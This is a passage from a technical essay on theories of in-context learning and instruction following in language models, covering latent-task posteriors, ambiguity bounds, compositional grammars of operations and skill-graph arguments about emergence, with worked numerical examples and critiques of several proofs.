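The order of the demonstrations mattered too. The team tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Order makes no difference in the simple formula for the posterior, which multiplies one factor per demonstration. It can matter in a hidden Markov model, because the end of one demonstration affects what is likely to come next, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this variation an ideal predictor would also have.

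In a version of GINC with 12 tasks and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with one or a few demonstrations than with none, and it recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations lower accuracy because their structure is unnatural and they provide too little evidence to compensate. The zero-shot prompt was a bare input, such as the start of a sentence, so this test didn't involve instructions either.

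Xie and colleagues tested a real model, GPT-3, on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model completes a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short example passages and 70.7% with five passages about twice as long, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the longer prompt gave 69.6%, while using ten different short ones gave 71.4%. These results are consistent with the idea that extra text helps only when it carries new evidence about the task, but differences of a percentage point or so are weak evidence.

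### Zero-shot prompts and ambiguity

A theory that covers instructions has to work without demonstrations. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) prove such a result in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. It holds for any prompt $x$ in a latent-task model, including an instruction.

They call the task with the largest posterior the dominant task, written $t_x$ here, and define the ambiguity of the prompt as the probability that remains for all the other tasks:

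$$A(x)=1-p(t_x\mid x).$$

The approach builds on *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023), which classifies languages as unambiguous or slightly ambiguous and attributes several abilities of language models to Bayesian inference.

Ambiguity limits how far the ideal prediction can be from the prediction for the dominant task alone. Subtracting one from the other gives

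$$p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x,t_x)=\sum_{t\neq t_x}p(t\mid x)\,\big[p(y\mid x,t)-p(y\mid x,t_x)\big].$$

Each bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$. The sum therefore can't exceed the total weight of the other tasks, $A(x)$.

A trained model $q$ also differs from the pretraining distribution $p$. Theorem 12 adds a bound on this pretraining error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of training data,

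$$\big|q(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x,t_x)\big|\le O\!\left(\frac{|V|^{n+2}\,r}{\sqrt[4]{Nn}}\right)+O\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{Nn}}\right)+A(x).$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $N$ the number of training documents, $n$ the maximum length of a document, and $r$ the length of the response. $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. In theory, a model trained on enough data will respond to an unambiguous instruction almost exactly as text for the dominant task would continue.

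The amount of data required is absurd. Take a vocabulary of 50,000, a response of one token, and ten trillion training tokens in documents of only ten tokens each, which is too short for the limerick request, let alone the letter. The first term is then

$$\frac{50{,}000^{12}}{\sqrt[4]{10^{13}}}\approx10^{53}.$$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of $10^{53}$ is uninformative. Bringing this term down to 1 would take more than $10^{225}$ tokens. Even for a toy language with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a maximum length of one token and ten million training tokens, the value is about 2,200.

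The omitted constants make matters worse. The proof assumes that every possible history and next token occur together with probability at least some $b>0$, and the constants include a factor of $1/b$. Since the number of possible sequences is astronomical, $b$ has to be minuscule. The same assumption means that no prompt lies outside the support. (A later section covers instructions that do, as well as an assumption with which Jiao and colleagues allow for some difference between training text and prompts.)

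The proof also relies on a network wide enough to store a separate prediction for each possible history. For ten-token documents, that width is of the order of $10^{51}$. Memorising every history is close to the opposite of generalising from seen prompts to unseen ones, which is what a theory of unseen instructions needs to explain.

None of this affects the ambiguity term, which follows from a few lines of algebra. A later review with the same first author (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*) gives a more defensible version of the result: the zero-shot error is at most the pretraining error plus the ambiguity. The review gives no number for the pretraining error, and notes that deriving one from the average KL divergence would require tracking how probable the relevant histories are.

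### The dominant task may not be the user's task

A prompt can have low ambiguity even when its dominant task is not the one the user had in mind. In the tiramisu example, the request without the cue has an ambiguity of only about 0.10, but the dominant task is to continue the list. An ideal model would respond with another request 90% of the time, and the error in Theorem 12 would be small. With the cue, the ambiguity is 0.09 and the dominant task is to answer. The cue makes the model much more useful but barely changes the ambiguity, which is the quantity in the theorem. To conclude from the theorem that a model follows an instruction, we must also assume that the dominant task is the one the user intended.

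The two-task example refutes Jiao and colleagues' Proposition 6, which states that a larger set of tasks can only reduce ambiguity or leave it unchanged. If the proposition were true, training on more kinds of text would automatically make instructions clearer. When answering is the only task, its posterior is 1 and the ambiguity is 0. Adding listing as a second task raises the ambiguity of the same request to about 0.10.

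The mistake is in the proof, which keeps every posterior probability fixed while adding new tasks. Posterior probabilities must add up to 1, so a new task that fits the prompt lowers the total probability of the old ones. Adding a task can also reduce ambiguity, if two tasks were tied and the new one fits far better than both. Adding tasks therefore doesn't always increase ambiguity or always reduce it. The proof of Theorem 12 doesn't use the proposition, so the mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

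Adding text to the prompt has a more predictable effect than adding tasks to pretraining. Jiao and colleagues prove that ambiguity falls, or at least doesn't rise, on average when the additional text comes from the pretraining distribution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes the similar point that prompts in general narrow the range of likely tasks on average, but an unusual prompt can widen it. For example, a cue that favours answering by 9.5 to 1 instead of 100 to 1 would make the two tasks equally likely and raise the ambiguity from 0.10 to 0.50. A user who wants an answer would still be better off, because the chance of a recipe rises to one half.

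Jiao and colleagues prove a separate bound for demonstrations, in which each demonstration multiplies the ambiguity term by the same factor. The term shrinks only if this factor is below 1, which depends on how ambiguous the demonstrations are and how unequal the priors are. In the tiramisu example, one prior is 19 times the other. If each demonstration on its own has an ambiguity of 0.05, the factor is about 1.1 (ignoring a correction for the influence of earlier demonstrations on later text), so the bound gets worse with every demonstration. If the ambiguity is 0.01, the factor is 0.21, and three demonstrations cut the term from 0.10 to less than 0.001. The researchers see this threshold as an improvement on Jiang's theory, which implied that demonstrations always help.

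But the bound assumes that the demonstrations and the bare query all have the same dominant task. Demonstrations of answered requests would break this assumption in the tiramisu example, because the query alone suggests a list. The result therefore covers only demonstrations that confirm the model's first guess. Xie and colleagues' theorem also covers demonstrations that correct it, since enough evidence outweighs any prior above zero.

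### Rare tasks, missing tasks and new combinations

The latent-task view explains well how a model can follow an instruction whose exact wording it has never seen. If the words are much more probable under the right task than under the others, the posterior will favour that task. The view also explains why small changes of format can have large effects, and why a prompt can bring out an ability that the model seemed to lack.

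A model needs more evidence to identify a rare task. If answering documents made up 0.05% of pretraining text instead of 5%, the request and the cue together would give a posterior of about 0.09 instead of 0.91. A second cue of the same strength would bring it back to 0.91. The mixture of pretraining text therefore strongly affects which task the model infers. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) present a theory in which making extreme tasks less rare in the mixture helps a model identify the right task when prompts differ from training data, but makes learning from limited training data harder. They tested this on numerical sequences, not on language.

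A task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero however many cues or demonstrations the user adds, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Tong and colleagues also point out that the posterior can't directly select a task that has zero probability in pretraining. The ideal predictor will instead give the most weight to whichever known tasks fit the prompt best. Its answers may still be right if one of those tasks happens to produce the same outputs as the missing one.

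The limerick request shows why this is a serious limitation. Suppose pretraining contains the tasks "summarise a letter", "write a limerick" and "hide a name", but no task that combines them. The prompt gives some support to each, so the posterior might spread its weight over all three. Drawing a response from their average amounts to picking one task at random, according to its posterior probability, and doing only that task. The user would get an ordinary summary, an unrelated limerick, or a copy of the letter with the name removed. Once the model has written a few words of one kind, those words become further evidence for that task, and the other tasks lose their remaining weight.

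Jiao and colleagues try to allow for combinations by treating a complex task as a sequence of known tasks, with demonstrations that spell out the intermediate steps. In their model, each pretraining document involves only one task, so any sequence that switches between tasks has a prior of zero. Their error bound therefore includes the difference between the pretraining prior and a prior that permits such sequences, multiplied by at least 1 divided by the probability of the prompt. If a prompt has 50 tokens and each has a probability of one in ten, the multiplier is at least $10^{50}$. The bound is informative only if the two priors are almost identical, which would mean the combination was hardly new. A sequence also doesn't quite fit the limerick, which has to satisfy all its conditions at once.

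The formula can account for "summarise a letter as a limerick without naming the sender" if we assume that this is itself a latent task with a small positive prior, but that assumption doesn't explain how a network learned to perform a task for which it had seen no text. Xie and colleagues propose, but did not test, splitting the latent variable into separate parts for meaning and form. A model might then handle pairings absent from its training text, provided it had learned operations, such as copying or reordering, that work on any content.

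## Third view: the model recombines operations found in language

A fixed list of tasks can't explain how a model carries out a combination that isn't on the list. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the list with a grammar, in which all text comes from combining a limited set of operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating something for each item in a list. A task is any combination of these operations, including one that no training document contains. The theorems cover only demonstrations, but the idea also suggests how a model might follow a new instruction.

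### From a tree of operations to a text

The theory starts from a finite set of named objects, such as countries and cities. A compositional attribute grammar then produces a document in two stages.

1. A probabilistic grammar builds a tree. It starts from a single node and applies rules, each with its own probability, that give a node its branches. Which rules are available depends only on the type of the node, not on the rest of the tree. Linguists call such a grammar context-free.
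2. A yield rule turns the tree into text. Nodes can carry attributes, which are objects such as "France", and pass them down to their branches. A node can also introduce a new attribute that is related to an old one, change the order of its branches, or use one branch several times with different attributes.

In the tree for a sentence that begins "Indonesia, particularly Jakarta, its capital, is", a node with the attribute $x=$ Indonesia introduces a second attribute, $y=\text{capital}(x)$, which is Jakarta. It passes both to the branches below, which produce the two names and the words around them. With $x=$ France, the same tree produces "France, particularly Paris, its capital, is". The yield rule therefore has to contain facts about the world as well as about grammar.

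Another document might go through the US states using a loop node, which repeats the same branch for each state. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals combines this loop with the capital operation from the other document. The training text need not contain such a list.

### The cost of a task and of repeating it

Hahn and Goyal measure the complexity of a tree $\tau$ by its description length $D[\tau]$, the number of nodes. Large trees can be very improbable, but there is a limit to how improbable:

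$$P(\tau)\ge e^{-\rho D[\tau]},$$

where $\rho$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grammar's rarest rule. If that probability is 1/1,000, then $\rho\approx6.9$, and each node lowers the probability of the tree by a factor of at most 1,000. In their examples, "capital" has a description length of 2. The number depends on what the grammar treats as a basic operation: "largest city" takes more nodes if the grammar has to build it from "city" and "population".

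The other quantity is the iteration complexity $R_n$, the extra cost of repeating an operation on $n$ different objects. Let $\theta$ be the tree for a single use of the operation, and $\tau$ a tree whose text can contain the $n$-fold repetition. $R_n$ is the smallest number for which, whatever the operation and the objects, some such $\tau$ satisfies

$$D[\tau]\le R_n+D[\theta]+\frac1\rho\ln\!\left[p_\tau\binom{|\Omega|}{n}\right].$$

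Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of objects in the world, and $p_\tau$ is the probability that the text of $\tau$ repeats the operation on exactly the chosen objects. The last term corrects for the number of possible choices. If the loop makes every choice equally often, this term is zero and $R_n$ is the number of extra nodes. A grammar with a loop node that can repeat any branch then has $R_n=1$, whether $n$ is 2 or 200. If long loops are rarer than short ones, $R_n$ grows slowly with $n$. For example, with $\rho=6.9$ and loops over $n$ objects occurring in proportion to $1/n^3$, $R_{100}$ is about 2.3.

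### A limit on the number of errors

Theorem 1 concerns a prompt that lists different inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ with their outputs $\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2),\dots$ and a separator after each pair. The predictor is ideal: it knows exactly how often every token follows every string in text from the grammar. After each input it guesses the output, then sees the right answer and moves on. On average over random choices of inputs, its total number of errors on $n$ inputs is at most

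$$O\big(R_n+D[\tau_\phi]\big),$$

where $\tau_\phi$ is the tree that expresses the task. The constant hidden in $O(\cdot)$ depends on the grammar's rules, the separator and the average length of documents, but not on $n$ or the number of objects. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the share of wrong answers falls to zero as the prompt gets longer.

The proof bounds how surprising the prompt can be. Some tree produces the whole list and needs only a few more nodes than $R_n+D[\tau_\phi]$, so the ideal predictor can't give the list too low a probability. By the chain rule, this bounds the total loss on the answers. Every error adds at least $\ln2$ to that loss, because the right answer has a probability of at most one half when another answer ranks first. The bound on the loss therefore also limits the number of errors.

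Putting figures into the proof gives an idea of the size of the bound. Suppose that $\rho=6.9$, $R_n=1$ and $D[\tau_\phi]=2$, that assembling the pairs and placing the loop in a document takes five more nodes, and that documents average 500 tokens. The limit is

$$\frac{6.9\times(1+2+5)+\ln 502}{\ln 2}\approx 89.$$

So the predictor makes at most 88 errors even if the prompt lists thousands of pairs. That is a weak guarantee for capitals, since the world has only about 195 countries, and each further node in the task adds another ten errors to the bound. Real models need far fewer demonstrations. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* that Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, reached at least 88% accuracy on capitals and four other simple tasks with no more than ten demonstrations. The theorem is more useful for understanding the causes of success than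 for its numbers.

### Why the shortest explanation wins

An ideal predictor has to weigh the different ways a prompt could have arisen. Suppose the prompt is a list of countries and capitals. The writer may have picked the second name in each line at random from 1,000 names, so that each match is a coincidence with a probability of 1/1,000. Or a loop may have applied the capital operation to each country. Suppose the loop explanation needs six more nodes, each of which lowers its probability by a factor of 1,000. That penalty applies only once, whereas each new line makes coincidence another 1,000 times less probable. Coincidence is therefore still 1,000 times more probable than the loop after five lines, but the two are equally probable after six, and the loop is 1,000 times more probable after seven.

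The same reasoning counts against needlessly complicated rules. A tree that names capitals and largest cities on alternate lines also fits "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris", but it has more nodes than a tree for capitals alone. Preferring shorter trees doesn't resolve the earlier ambiguity between capitals and largest cities, because their trees may be equally short. Theorem 1 allows the predictor to answer "New York" for the USA and learn from the correction, but a user who asks only that one question gets the wrong answer.

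The preference for short explanations doesn't depend on this particular grammar. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) derives a related result, that minimising next-token loss amounts to minimising both the training error and the complexity of the model the network implicitly learns from its context. If Hahn and Goyal's restricted grammar is replaced with one that can express every computer program, description length becomes the length of the shortest program that produces a text, and the ideal predictor becomes the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), that predictor's total squared error in any computable environment is at most a constant times the environment's complexity, however long it predicts.

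### Why the grammar must allow repetition

A context-free grammar with ordinary concatenation can't give this guarantee. Its branches develop independently, so the second line of a list need not apply the same operation as the first. To guarantee twenty lines of capitals, the tree must specify the operation twenty times. Its size therefore grows in proportion to $n$, and Hahn and Goyal set $R_n$ to infinity. Adding a special rule for lists of capitals would help only with capitals.

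Linguists have other reasons to think that natural language goes beyond context-free grammars. One example is gapping, as in "Anna ordered soup, Ben salad and Clara fish", where one verb applies to several pairs of subject and object. Theorem 1 needs only a grammar that can repeat an operation in a way like this. Adding unrelated or even misleading rules can slow learning but cannot prevent it.

The second view also relies on repetition. Hahn and Goyal point out that the hidden Markov mixtures of Xie and colleagues assume that similar text about different people appears together. In the deletion experiment by Chen and colleagues, damaging repeated templates made GPT-2 much worse at learning from demonstrations, which suggests that repetition matters in real text too.

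*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. They tested small models on six tasks with demonstrations, including reversing a string and adding numbers. Models trained on text from context-free grammars did well at looking up an item from earlier in the prompt, but showed little ability on the other five. This result fits the theory quite well, because the theory rules out a general guarantee for such text but still allows success on some tasks.

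### What intermediate steps add

Some tasks apply one function to the result of another, such as finding the capital of the country where a person was born. Chain-of-thought prompting means that each demonstration includes the intermediate result, here the country, before the final answer. Theorem 2 shows why this can help. If the task composes $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the errors on the step that uses $\phi_1$ are at most

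$$O\big(R_n+D[\tau_{\phi_1}]\big),$$

on average over all possible functions $\phi_2$. The predictor can work out one step while treating the other as arbitrary. If the demonstrations contain only final answers, the bound involves the description length of the whole composition.

The advantage isn't guaranteed. If the two steps fail on different inputs, their errors add up, and the bound for the full answer is no better than before. If both fail only on the first few demonstrations, the overall error is close to that of the harder step. Giving the intermediate result after the answer doesn't provide this advantage, because the predictor has already had to solve the whole task.

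### Training small models on random programs

To see whether real networks behave like this, Hahn and Goyal created an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions, most of them random, that map objects to objects. They generated 500 million tokens of each of four kinds of text and trained transformers with up to 85 million parameters on each kind. They then tested the transformers on prompts with 2 to 14 demonstrations.

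| Training text | Results with 14 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Lists that apply one function to every object | Could apply a single function, nothing more |
| Five fixed hidden Markov models | Could do none of the tasks |
| A new hidden Markov model for each document | Above chance on logical rules, but not on classification or composition |
| Output of random programs | Above chance on every group of tasks, and almost perfect on the simplest |

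The random programs form a minimal compositional attribute grammar. They can loop over objects, introduce an object related to a known one, print names, and choose between actions with "if". In one of the logical rules, the model receives two objects and must find a third that links them. One function leads from the first object to the third, and another leads from the third to the second (or the other way round).

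The four kinds of text differ in both variety and structure, so the table alone doesn't show which matters. Removing single features from the programs tests this more cleanly. When the programs lacked loops or the ability to introduce related objects, the models could not learn from demonstrations at all. Removing "if" did not visibly hurt performance, even on tasks whose definitions contain an "or". This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because such tasks should have become much more difficult to express.

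The programs produced text that looked like a test prompt in fewer than 0.02% of documents. When the researchers retrained a 21-million-parameter model without those documents, its accuracies stayed close to the original ones.

Other results match the theorems. Rules with longer definitions needed more demonstrations, and adding functions to the world made the tasks harder. Adding objects did not make them harder, and with 300 objects instead of 30, the models learned even the longest rules almost perfectly. Hahn and Goyal suggest that with more objects, a prompt is less likely to fit a wrong rule by accident.

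Accuracy often stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, although the training loss fell smoothly. The theorems don't predict this, since they describe a predictor that has finished learning. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes that such jumps are most meaningful when several tasks improve together as the model learns some structure in the data. Hahn and Goyal found signs of this. They applied simple classifiers, called probes, to the internal activity of the 21-million-parameter model to identify which functions linked neighbouring tokens. The probes became much more accurate after the model had trained on about 70 million tokens, around the time that its accuracy rose on many of the logical tasks. Different tasks still improved at different times.

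The probes worked best on the middle of the model's three layers. In the top layer, the model drew on earlier tokens that played the same role in the document as the one it was about to predict. When the researchers restricted the top layer to those tokens, the model's predictions improved, but the same restriction in lower layers made them worse. The model apparently worked out the structure of the text first and then used it to find the relevant earlier examples.

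Bakalova and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Gemma-2 2B by changing which information passed between parts of the prompt. Lower layers represented the individual demonstrations, and higher layers combined them to identify the task. On the capitals task, a version of the model that processed each demonstration in isolation kept less than 60% of its normal accuracy. Letting information pass from earlier demonstrations to later ones restored accuracy to at least 90% of normal with ten demonstrations. This supports the idea that a real model infers a task from the prompt as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model uses anything like a grammar, so it fits the second view equally well.

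### Functions that never occurred together

The experiment most relevant to unseen instructions involves two functions, $f_2$ and $f_3$, that never appeared in the same training program. The models still used them together in most of the logical tasks, and accuracy fell significantly only on some of the longest rules. But no model could apply one function to the result of the other in a single step. When the demonstrations included the intermediate result before the answer, even the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, succeeded.

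Theorem 1 doesn't explain these successes. It assumes that the pretraining distribution contains a tree for the task, and here no program could use both functions. The trained networks went beyond the theory, at least in a tiny world where every function works in the same way. (A later section discusses tests of recombination in larger models.)

Hahn and Goyal also tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on strings of ten letters, with operations such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last letters. There are about $1.4\times10^{14}$ such strings, so the test cases are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The model needed fewer demonstrations for simpler rules, and intermediate steps helped more when they came before the answer than when they came after it. But this model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the results provide little evidence about pretraining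 alone.

### An ideal predictor and a trained network

Theorem 1 assumes a predictor that has already learned the pretraining distribution. That distribution gives some probability to every combination that the grammar allows, whereas a finite training set contains only some of them. The theorem therefore assumes that the model has learned the grammar from a sample, but how it does so is much of what a theory of unseen instructions has to explain.

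Cowsik and colleagues trained some models on the output of random programs in a language that can express any computation. An ideal predictor of such text would eventually learn any computable pattern, but the real models learned almost nothing from demonstrations. Useful patterns were extremely rare. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that printed Fibonacci numbers. When a second model learned to choose programs suited to the first model's current level, performance improved on all six tasks. So the right operations probably have to be common in the training text, not just possible, and appear when the network is able to learn them.

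Larger models can also copy an example instead of combining operations. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to combine two endings for made-up words, using definitions in the prompt. Six strongly favored an answer copied from the closest example.

### From demonstrations to an instruction

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that a task description alone sometimes works almost as well as demonstrations. Hahn and Goyal suggest that instructions provide additional cues about the process that produced a text, but they leave the details to richer grammars.

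An extension would need to specify how likely an instruction is under each tree. The ideal predictor could then weigh trees as it weighs latent tasks. Suppose the right tree has four more nodes than a simpler one, and each extra node lowers a tree's prior probability by a factor of 1,000. The predictor will then favour the right tree only if the instruction is more than $10^{12}$ times as probable under it. Three phrases that each favour the right tree by 20,000 to 1 would be enough.

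This view depends on the training text linking individual phrases to operations, and on those links still holding in new combinations. If the text linked only whole requests to whole answers, a new request would have no tree. The grammar could capture these links by having each operation add a phrase to the request and a corresponding step to the answer. This change seems feasible because Hahn and Goyal note that their proofs also work for grammars whose branches produce several pieces of text, but they have not proved a result without demonstrations.

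The instruction must also be a reliable sign of what comes next. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates the value of a task description for an ideal predictor that has to estimate five unknown numbers. In one case, a very precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that it describes another task, its value falls to 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more precise hardly helps. Once the prompt contains 100 demonstrations, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5, because the demonstrations in the prompt help confirm that it applies. A base model that has often seen one request followed by another faces a similar problem, because even a perfectly clear instruction may not describe the text that comes next.

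For the limerick request, a suitable tree might start from a node whose attributes are the letter and its sender. A summarising operation picks out the main events and replaces the sender with a role, such as "a tenant". A limerick operation passes one rhyme sound to the first, second and fifth lines and another to the third and fourth. The branches that print the poem never receive the sender's name, so the name can't appear in it, and the first line can introduce the tenant. Unlike a mixture of separate tasks, the tree applies all the conditions to the same five lines.

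In this grammar, a node can arrange and repeat the text of its branches but can't inspect or alter what that text contains, so the grammar can't generate an ordinary limerick first and then delete the name.

This tree is only a sketch. The theorems deal with functions on a fixed, finite set of objects, and Hahn and Goyal leave longer inputs such as whole texts to future work. They extend Theorem 1 to tasks with more than one acceptable output, such as writing a limerick. But if the tree had 30 nodes, the bound calculated earlier would allow 367 errors, making it of little use even to someone with hundreds of finished examples. If a user provides only the instruction, success depends on how strongly the network has learned from its training text to associate "as a limerick" and "without naming the sender" with the right operations, and on whether it can apply both when the phrases first appear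 together.

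## Fourth view: lower prediction loss brings competence at combined skills

Hahn and Goyal's theorem is about a predictor that has already learned how language combines its operations. The fourth view starts from how well a real network predicts new text, which developers can measure. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023; a different Goyal) argue that a model with a low enough loss must be competent at most combinations of skills, including many that its training text never contained. Their theorems are about understanding text and don't cover instructions or demonstrations, but Skill-Mix, a test inspired by the theory, does use instructions.

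### A graph of skills and texts

The theory divides text into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece takes several skills. Arora and Goyal borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to work out who "they" are, which takes some grasp of causes and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

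The skill graph has a node for each skill, a node for each piece of text, and a line between each skill and every text that requires it. Arora and Goyal assume that every text requires the same number of skills, $k$, drawn at random from the full set. They don't list the skills or define what it means to combine them.

To test comprehension, they imagine inserting cloze questions into the text, which are multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as options. A model's competence on a skill is, roughly, the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. Its competence on a set of up to $k$ skills is the same share among texts that require the whole set. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one caused the error. This can understate the model's competence, but it avoids having to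 decide which skill failed.

### Excess entropy and scale

Arora and Goyal call the KL divergence in the expected loss "excess entropy". It is the part of the loss that a better model can remove. If a human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence and the model gives each of the two options a probability of 1/2, the model's loss on the question is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, all of it excess entropy.

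To find out how excess entropy changes as models grow, they use a scaling law, a formula that other researchers fitted to the losses of a family of models called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=1.61+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They interpret 1.61 as the unpredictability of the text, so the other two terms add up to the excess entropy. Ten times as many parameters divide the second term by $10^{0.34}\approx2.2$, and ten times as many tokens divide the third by $10^{0.28}\approx1.9$. Increasing both tenfold therefore roughly halves the excess, but takes about a hundred times as much computation.

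| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.10 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.73 | 0.12 |

The total loss falls by only 12% from the first row to the second, so an improvement in loss that looks small can accompany a large change in ability. To connect loss to ability, Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on cloze questions closely tracks its excess entropy, for example to within a factor of 1.1.

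### From fewer mistakes to competence at sets of skills

Say that a model fails a text if its total loss on that text's questions is at least 1/2. If the average loss per text is $\delta$, the model can fail at most a fraction $\theta=2\delta$ of texts. These failures might all involve the same few skills. We can't rule this out by assuming the failures are random, because which texts a model fails may depend on the skill graph in unknown ways.

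Theorem 14 limits how concentrated the failures can be. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the skills were bad, each with a failure rate more than $\beta$ times the average. Then more than a fraction $\beta\alpha$ of the lines from failed texts would lead to bad skills, although a line drawn at random has only a probability of $\alpha$ of doing so. With enough lines, such a coincidence is extremely improbable for any one choice of failed texts. But there are also very many ways to choose them, and the improbability has to outweigh that number. It does if

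$$k\,\theta\;\mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)>H(\theta),$$

which is a shorter way of writing the theorem's condition. Here the KL divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with probability $\beta\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and $H(\theta)=-\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)$ measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. When the condition holds, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of skills have a failure rate of at most $\beta\theta$. For example, if texts require eight skills and the model fails 10% of them, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most 31%. If it fails 5% of texts, that limit drops to 16%.

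The argument extends to pairs of skills if we join random pairs of texts. Each double text requires 16 skills, which we can treat as eight random pairs. The model fails a double text if it fails either half, so the failure rate at most doubles. But tenfold growth in parameters and data halves the failure rate, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold growth extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third extends it to sets of eight.

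The doubling is only a lower bound, and a simple average gives a better one. Because skills mix at random, picking four random skills and then a random text that requires them amounts to picking a random text. The average failure rate over sets of four is therefore $\theta$, the same as for single skills. If $\theta$ is 5%, at most a fifth of the sets can have a failure rate above 25%. By contrast, the argument from joined texts only limits the rate to 31% for pairs and 56% for sets of four. Within this theory, competence at sets of up to $k$ skills doesn't lag behind competence at single skills on average, and the apparent lag comes from the method of proof.

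### Why most of the sets must be new

The training text can't contain more than a small share of these sets. From 10,000 skills one can form

$$\binom{10{,}000}{4}\approx4.2\times10^{14}$$

sets of four. A text that uses eight skills contains $\binom84=70$ of them. A training corpus of $10^{11}$ such texts therefore contains at most $7\times10^{12}$ different sets, which is less than 2% of the total. A model that is competent at 10% of all sets must have learned to handle some that it never saw. In fact, at least five in six of the sets it can handle would be new to it.

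The scaling law makes competence at combined skills plausible because it describes the loss on new text. If skills mix at random, a new text with eight skills contains 70 sets of four, and on average only about one of those sets occurred in training. A model that could use skills only in sets it had seen in training would fail on nearly every new text, so its loss could not keep falling as the law predicts.

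### How much depends on the assumptions

The counting is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on skills mixing at random. Suppose the 10,000 skills belong to 100 topics with 100 skills each, and every text stays within one topic. Then only about $3.9\times10^8$ sets of four skills can occur. The same corpus could include each set about 18,000 times, so a model could reach a very low loss without being able to handle any set it hadn't seen. Arora and Goyal allow for different kinds of text, such as news and mathematics, but they assume that skills still mix at random within each kind.

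Real text probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, argue that a few combinations of skills are common and most are rare, and that related skills cluster together. They used the clusters to choose combinations for 4,000 synthetic training examples, and compared these with 4,000 examples that mixed skills at random. On a test of complex instructions, all six models scored higher overall when trained on the clustered examples, by between 2.3 points for one base model and 18.7 for an instruction-tuned one. Random mixing seems to produce some combinations that make little sense. These results are only indirect evidence about how skills mix in pretraining text.

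The assumption about cloze questions is also hard to check. Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess entropy at some point in a text is $\epsilon$, there is a two-way question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The question is which of two long lists contains the word, so it hardly tests comprehension. The square root also makes the bound weak, since halving $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the limit on errors only from 20% to 14%. A model might also lower its loss by getting better at predicting names or punctuation, without understanding texts any better.

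Taken literally, the assumption means the theorem guarantees little about today's models. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table has an excess entropy of 0.25, so it could fail about half of all texts. With eight skills per text, the theorem's limit on the failure rate for the best 80% of skills is above 100%. Under this scaling law, reducing $\theta$ to 10% would require roughly 14 trillion parameters and 280 trillion tokens. Newer architectures may do much better, but the theory is more useful for explaining how loss and skills could be related than for producing numerical estimates.

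Nobody can measure excess entropy directly, because that requires knowing how unpredictable the text is. For example, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss on the company's own code was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.6, the excess almost halved, from 0.31 to 0.16, but if it is 0.3, the excess fell by only a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.46.

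The biggest gap is that the theory takes the scaling law as given. The law already implies that networks generalise to new text. Arora and Goyal work out what this means for skills, but they don't explain why a network trained to predict text would generalise at all. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) also model how learning proceeds. In their model, a network learns a concept from a text once it knows all the other concepts in that text. From this they derive the rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, but they don't derive the formula for the loss.

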